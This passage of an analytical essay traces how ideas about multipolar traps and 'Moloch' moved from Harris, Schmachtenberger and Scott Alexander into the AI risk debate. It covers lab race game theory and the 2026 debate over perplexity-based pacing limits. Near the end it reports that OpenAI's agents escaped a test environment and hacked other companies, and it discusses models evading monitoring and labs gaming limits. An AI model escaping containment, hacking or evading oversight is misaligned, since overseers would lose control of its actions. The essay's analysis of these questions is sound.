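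The poaching example shows that problems affect one another, but not that they have the same cause. Harris's favourite comparison, to climate change, has the same weakness. He told Rutt that dying coral, nitrogen runoff and the loss of species in the Amazon looked like separate problems until a single model of climate change connected them. But the runoff comes mainly from farming, and the Amazon is losing species mainly because people are clearing the forest. Warming makes both problems worse but is not the main cause of either. The harms of social media could also have different main causes, in which case a reform that reduced addiction might do little about disinformation.

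The two men continued the discussion with listeners in Your Undivided Attention's *YUA Podcast Club*, and late in 2021 they appeared on The Joe Rogan Experience in the episode *Tristan Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger*. The episode description lists Harris as president of the Center and Schmachtenberger as a founding member of the Consilience Project.

Harris was also on the Consilience Project's 2021 list of staff and advisers, and the project's Zak Stein has worked directly with the Center. Harris said on The Great Simplification that Stein, the Center and some other groups had started the AI Psychological Harms Coalition, which works with the University of North Carolina to collect accounts of harm from chatbots. Neither link amounts to a shared board or budget, and the coalition is evidence of Stein's ties to the Center rather than the project's.

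### "The AI Dilemma"

Harris was calling social media an AI problem long before chatbots. In the Neurohacker interview he said that Facebook's news feed was already the kind of runaway AI that some researchers feared for the future, and that it pursued the simple goal of keeping people on the site. In a November 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he described the AI behind social media as humanity's first contact with a misaligned AI.

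Even so, Harris admits that he wasn't following the field when he and his co-founder Aza Raskin got calls from people inside AI laboratories in January 2023. The callers told them that a great leap in capability was coming, that the race between companies was out of control, and that somebody had to alert Washington and the public. Harris asked why the people who had worked on AI safety for years didn't have this under control. He and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people and used what they learned in a talk, "The AI Dilemma", in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The Center made AI its main focus. By this account, laboratory employees prompted the change, and Schmachtenberger had no part in it.

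The talk gives three rules: inventing a technology creates new responsibilities, a technology that confers power starts a race, and a race without coordination ends in tragedy. The last two describe the multipolar trap in terms that officials can easily remember. The similarity doesn't prove that Schmachtenberger influenced Harris, who had seen the same pattern in the food industry a decade earlier.

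In his 2026 conversation with Hagens, who also admires Schmachtenberger, Harris credits Schmachtenberger for the saying about gods, the idea that every wisdom tradition puts restraint at its centre, the slogan "enlightenment or bust" and a quotation from the engineer Charles Kettering, that a problem well stated is half solved. (The quotation had been the title of the 2021 episode.) Harris presents the game theory as his own.

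In that part of the argument, AI gives an advantage in every other contest, from hacking to business to schoolwork, so nobody feels able to go without it. Elon Musk distrusted Google and helped to start OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's safety staff distrusted OpenAI and started Anthropic. Each group believed it would be the safer steward, and each sped up the race. The pattern of credit fits the history fairly well, since Harris had the idea of the race before he met Schmachtenberger and took the moral language from him afterwards. That language is also starting to appear without credit to Schmachtenberger. In its notes to an April 2026 interview, The Singju Post (2026) wrote of god-like powers that need wisdom and prudence without naming a source.

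Harris is more hopeful about existing governments than Schmachtenberger. He wants an international agreement covering AI systems that humans could lose control of, and he points out that rivals have cooperated before. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox, and India and Pakistan kept their treaty on sharing the Indus rivers through several wars, until India suspended it in 2025. If such cases are a fair guide, Hall was too quick to conclude that competition between societies must end in disaster. But a country might gain a great deal by cheating on an AI treaty, whereas cheating on smallpox gained it nothing. Harris concedes that success isn't likely.

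### The evidence on social media

In December 2020 the careers organization 80,000 Hours challenged Harris on the strength of the evidence for his story, which it said sounded plausible. Its *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* notes that many fears about new technology look foolish later, such as Socrates' expectation that writing would ruin people's memories. It also grants that some don't, since the printing press probably did help to cause religious wars.

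Harris has sometimes been careless with evidence. On Rutt's show he illustrated endless scrolling with an experiment from a Cornell food laboratory, in which people ate about three quarters more soup from bowls that secretly refilled. The result may still be right, but it was a poor choice of evidence after Cornell found the laboratory's head, Brian Wansink, guilty of academic misconduct in 2018. Harris also told Rutt that serious depressive symptoms among teenage girls had risen by 170 per cent after 2010, around the time that social apps came to phones. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't establish that the apps caused the rise, because other things also changed in those years.

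He usually answers that social media differs in kind from the newspapers and television that people worried about before. People carry it everywhere, it shows them what their friends think and do, a powerful computer predicts what will keep them watching, and each person gets a different version. He says somebody who knew only ordinary bombs might think an atomic bomb was just a bigger one. These are good reasons to expect social media to do more harm than television did, but they don't measure the harm.

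Harris has better evidence in Facebook's own research, which found that 64 per cent of the people who joined extremist groups on the site did so through its recommendations, as the Wall Street Journal reported in 2020. This is a direct observation of the mechanism he describes, although some of those people would no doubt have found the groups anyway.

Harris seems more aware of the problem now that his subject is AI. He told Hagens that he could sound as if he were calling six anecdotes a trend, and he offered the coalition with Stein as a way to gather proper data. Its donated cases may well show how a chatbot can harm someone, but they can't show how often this happens, because people who weren't harmed have little reason to send in their conversations.

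## How "Moloch" and "multipolar traps" moved between these circles and the AI risk debate

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, popularized the phrase "multipolar trap" in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Harris uses the phrase, and it fits Hall's account of Game A. Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children. Allen Ginsberg put him in the 1950s poem "Howl", among banks, prisons and armies, and many readers take him to stand for capitalism. Alexander thought capitalism was only part of what Moloch represents. He argued that people keep up arrangements they all hate because nobody is in charge. Each person responds sensibly to what everyone else is doing, and the result suits none of them. Alexander uses "Moloch" as the name for whatever produces such results.

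One of his 14 examples is about rats that arrive on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short, and then the rats that give up art to look for food raise more young. After enough generations no rat makes art, and the rats are no better fed than before. Each competitor gains by giving up something it values, but once all of them have done so, nobody is ahead and what they valued is gone. Arms races work in a similar way, as do bidding wars in which parents take second jobs to afford houses near good schools.

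Alexander also gave four reasons why life isn't much worse than it is: people have resources to spare, bodies have physical limits, businesses and politicians must please customers and voters, and people can coordinate through laws and customs. New technology can undo the first three. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably so that they come to work, but it wouldn't need them if robots could pick the coffee. Alexander wrote that the limit of multipolar traps as technology approaches infinity is "very bad".

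His solution was also technological. He drew on *Superintelligence*, a book the philosopher Nick Bostrom published that same summer, and ended by hoping for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to stop ruinous competition everywhere. He called it a Gardener.

Bostrom's book uses "multipolar" differently, to describe an outcome in which many AI systems or their owners hold power, rather than a single power, a "singleton", that controls everything. Multipolar traps can occur without AI, as in the rats example, and a world with many AI powers could avoid them if the powers made and kept agreements. That usually gets harder as the number of independent powers grows.

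### Two labs in a race

Suppose two AI labs each choose whether to be careful or to rush. These invented numbers show how well one lab does, depending on what its rival chooses.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Lab rushes | 4 | 2 |

If its rival is careful, a lab gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If its rival rushes, the lab gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Each lab therefore does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had been careful. This can happen even if neither lab is greedy or stupid.

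If a regulator takes 2 points from every lab that rushes, rushing brings 2 points against a careful rival and 0 against a rushing one, while care still brings 3 and 1. Both labs now prefer to be careful, and nobody pays the penalty. Without the penalty, rushing gains a lab 1 point in either case, so a penalty of 2 deters it only if the regulator catches more than half of the labs that rush.

Repeated rounds can keep labs careful without a regulator. Suppose that once one lab rushes, the others respond by rushing in every later round. A lab that rushes today then gains 1 point now and loses 1 in each later round, so being careful is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always above 50%. This is Hall's point about small bands, and it fails if the winner of an AI race gets so far ahead that there is no next round.

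### What Schmachtenberger added

Schmachtenberger treats rivalry as a "generator function", an underlying cause of many different risks, that grows more dangerous as technology improves. On his view, a treaty on nuclear missiles would still leave the dangers of engineered viruses and AI.

Alexander had already covered most of this, as well as the two bad "attractors" that Schmachtenberger described in 2021, chaos and oppression. Alexander wrote that someone with a god's-eye view could coordinate everything perfectly, "but then you risk Stalin", while a world with no central authority falls into every multipolar trap. The two men differ mainly about what to do. Alexander accepts a central authority if it is a benevolent machine, whereas Schmachtenberger's third attractor relies on educated citizens.

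So far the third attractor is mostly a list of requirements. They can be met at least in part, since democracies already punish fraud and murder without being tyrannies. But a democracy's police are far stronger than any one citizen, and no one is that much stronger than the nuclear powers. His other addition, fragility, seems more useful to me, because a long supply chain can break down even when nobody is competing.

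### Who used the words, and when

Alexander's essay reached AI researchers without help from Game B. *Moloch*, a post from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, documents their borrowing from it. The post told readers to read the essay before continuing and said that the institute might do some research on the idea.

Less is documented on the Game B side. Schmachtenberger was writing about generator functions by June 2018, and Hall and then Harris talked about multipolar traps on The Jim Rutt Show around the end of 2019. A blogger summarizing *Meditations on Moloch* says that Schmachtenberger and others in Game B have been talking about such traps since Alexander's essay came out, but gives no evidence that they took the idea from him.

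The phrase is unusual enough that most people who use it probably got it from Alexander, directly or indirectly. The idea is much older. Game theorists were studying the prisoner's dilemma by 1950, and Rutt and Hall were contrasting Game B with Game A in 2013, a year before Alexander's essay.

Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who trained in astrophysics, brought "Moloch" to a wider audience with a series of videos. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (November 2023), she said Alexander's essay "inspired me so much to start making videos". She likes the name because it gives people a villain to picture. One of her examples is beauty filters on Instagram. She found that she no longer liked the original photo after using one, but anyone trying to become an influencer loses out by refusing to use them.

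Boeree also told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that she had "heard" Moloch described as "the generator function" of many catastrophic risks. She didn't say who described it that way, but "generator function" is Schmachtenberger's term, and he and Boeree recorded a long conversation about AI and Moloch in 2023, so he is probably her source. When Greenberg asked about Game B, she said she was no expert, though it sounded "very cool" in principle. Alexander certainly influenced her, but there is little sign that Game B influenced her much.

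Her two ways out of a trap resemble the two camps at Staunton. One is to redesign the rules so that selfish behaviour does less harm. The other is to show people where their behaviour leads, so that they accept a small loss for the common good. But reformers of all kinds have divided in this way, and she could easily have thought of the two options on her own.

The physicist Max Tegmark helped organize the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He discussed the proposal on Lex Fridman's podcast, where "Moloch" came up several times, according to Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch* (2023). The blogger didn't understand the word, looked it up and found Alexander's essay. Tegmark may have read the essay too, or picked up the word from someone like Boeree. By then it was common enough in discussions of AI that its use is weak evidence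 of a tie to anyone.

"Moloch" has since appeared in the titles of research papers. Batu El and James Zou took the name from Alexander for "Moloch's Bargain", their paper on competing language models, according to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*.

### Landry's argument

Forrest Landry, Schmachtenberger's and Hall's colleague from San Diego, reached the AI debate by a separate route. He argues that nobody can keep sufficiently advanced AI safe in the long run, however careful its makers are. Remmelt Ellen has presented this argument, with explicit credit to Landry, on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. Ellen is an organizer of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to safety research.

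Landry's argument starts with AI that can maintain and reproduce its own machinery. Its parts will vary a little as it copies and replaces them, and variations that help parts last and spread will accumulate, whether or not the designers wanted them. Machines also do well in conditions that kill living things. Chip factories need extreme heat and poisonous chemicals, and machines don't need air or fresh water. Over a long enough time, Landry thinks, selection will push the environment towards what suits machines. Preventing this would require a control system to detect and correct every harmful effect of the machinery on the world, and he holds that no system could model enough of the world to do so.

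This is selection, as in Alexander's example of the rats, but it doesn't depend on competition between companies. A single careful lab with no rivals would face the same problem. A penalty for rushing wouldn't help, and the only remedy is not to build the AI.

I think the claim about control is the weakest step. A thermostat keeps a room warm without modelling the air in it, and engineers can copy software so exactly that there is very little variation for selection to act on. Landry and Ellen can answer that a thermostat controls one known quantity, while evolving machinery keeps producing new effects, and that exact copies of a program can still do unexpected things in a changing world. That answer is fair, but it supports the claim that nobody can guarantee safety forever, which is much weaker than the claim that disaster is certain.

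### Does the trap explain so much?

Boeree told Greenberg that Moloch is arguably the source of the world's biggest problems. An obvious objection is that people often cooperate. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that his pessimism would fade if he assumed just 95 per cent instead.

That isn't enough in the example of the two labs, where a lab that valued its rival's points at 5 per cent of its own would still rush. It would have to value them at more than 50 per cent before taking care became the better choice. But the example leaves out everyone else. If rushing endangers millions of people, even slight concern for each of them could outweigh a lab's gain. So Nintil's point is stronger for dangers that threaten everybody than for ordinary business competition, provided the people in charge believe in the danger.

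The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying communities that share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. Many had managed these resources for centuries without ruining them, and without private ownership or control by a distant government. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no household could send more cows to the summer pasture than it could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of the fines. This fits the logic of the trap well, since the villagers had made cheating unprofitable, but it counts against the view that only a supreme authority can do so.

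Boeree's own example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, which worked like the penalty in the earlier example. It was an easier case than AI, because industry could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. The ozone problem also began through ignorance rather than as a trap. Manufacturers adopted the chemicals around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and nobody knew about the damage until the 1970s. Competition later made it harder to stop.

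Some traps are weaker than they look. Alexander thought that no scientist could switch alone to stricter statistics without losing out, since stricter methods produce fewer exciting results. A reader on LessWrong answered that scientists could give more respect to colleagues who were slightly stricter than average, which would raise the standard without everyone having to switch at once. Since then, many journals have begun to accept studies before the results are in, which reduces the reward for exciting findings. Boeree herself gained followers by speaking out against beauty filters.

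Defenders of the theory can accept all of this and reply that AI is a harder case. The villagers of Törbel could count cows and had many years to correct mistakes, whereas AI companies can hide what they are doing, and one bad mistake might leave no chance to correct it. Technology also keeps bringing new dangers, so a good record isn't enough. If each of 50 new technologies carried an independent 5 per cent chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving them all would be about 8 per cent.

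That is the best argument for talking about a generator function. But it assumes people don't get better at handling danger. If the risk started at 5 per cent and halved with each technology, the chance of surviving all 50 would be about 90 per cent. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether institutions learn faster than dangers grow, which the theory of traps can't settle.

### What effective altruists made of the metacrisis

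Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. In January 2023 somebody asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why the community paid so little attention to Schmachtenberger and the Consilience Project, who also worry about the end of civilization. Someone had tried to introduce the sensemaking scene to the forum in an earlier post, and one reader replied that they had never heard of it.

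Several people explained that there was too little to read. They had found mostly YouTube videos, and few texts that defined the concept of a metacrisis and argued for it. The first person to reply called the concept "pretty sus" but said this was an uninformed first impression. Others thought effective altruists already had the useful part under names such as "Moloch". One of them wanted problems with a clear solution, good evidence and a way to tell whether the solution was working, and gave reform of voting methods as an example.

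A commenter who had written about Game B was 75 per cent confident that civilizations like ours don't inherently destroy themselves, and 90 per cent confident that Game B was needlessly vague. Another commenter had looked through the project's essay on technology and values and found it mostly lucid, but too hopeful that designers could predict the social effects of what they make, when people can't even agree on the effects social media has already had.

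The objection I find hardest to answer came from a commenter who agreed that coordination was an underrated problem. They disputed a favourite saying of both Schmachtenberger and Harris, that a problem well understood is half solved. They argued that you need working institutions to reform broken ones, and you lack them. They preferred to find groups that still function well and help them grow.

The metacrisis had defenders too. One complained that effective altruists could do a great deal of good in one area while the systems that keep everyone alive failed around them. When another user asked for dates, this defender gave even odds of a permanent loss of civilization's capacities within 30 years. The person who had asked the original question said it might be dangerous to solve risks one at a time, because each solution could require more surveillance and central control, until those controls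 became the threat. This person thought some effective altruists wouldn't mind, because they hoped for an AI singleton anyway.

That last remark points to a more fundamental disagreement than the complaints about YouTube. Someone who expects a benevolent superintelligence to take charge will see little need for a third attractor, while someone who fears any such concentration of power will see Alexander's Gardener as part of the danger. Not all effective altruists want a singleton, and the thread is a small sample of them, but it shows that people can share a theory of traps and still want opposite solutions.

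### The AI companies' proposals

The leading AI companies now face a version of the two-lab problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described it in those terms in July. By then, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September, executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they couldn't safely slow on their own.

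On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented such limits as a way to preserve human control. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Nothing connects the proposal to Game B or Schmachtenberger, and OpenAI would know about competition between labs without them.

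Part of OpenAI's reasoning is exactly that of the trap. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that careful labs don't fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause shows that a lab will sometimes be careful alone, at least for a while and after a frightening accident. But the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it or what would happen to one that didn't. As in the example, each lab would still gain by breaking the agreement because there is no penalty.

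OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a few days before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer answered with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called this "responding in kind", which is how tit-for-tat players build cooperation. The stakes were modest, though, since a company gives up much less by publishing a graph than by leaving its next model untrained.

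Kaplan doubted that a limit could rest on perplexity alone. Perplexity measures what a model learns from reading text in the first stage of training, but not what it learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, predict text almost equally well, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable overall, at 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

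A limit might make things worse. Kaplan expects labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Labs could also cheat by worsening a model's score without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, even though it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think the limit would be better than nothing, but worse than other ways of slowing down.

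If labs can disguise their progress this easily, the chance of catching a cheat may well be below one half, and then even the penalty in the example would fail. Kaplan wants to track not only perplexity but also what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Faking all four would be harder, but the labs would have to agree on four limits instead of one.
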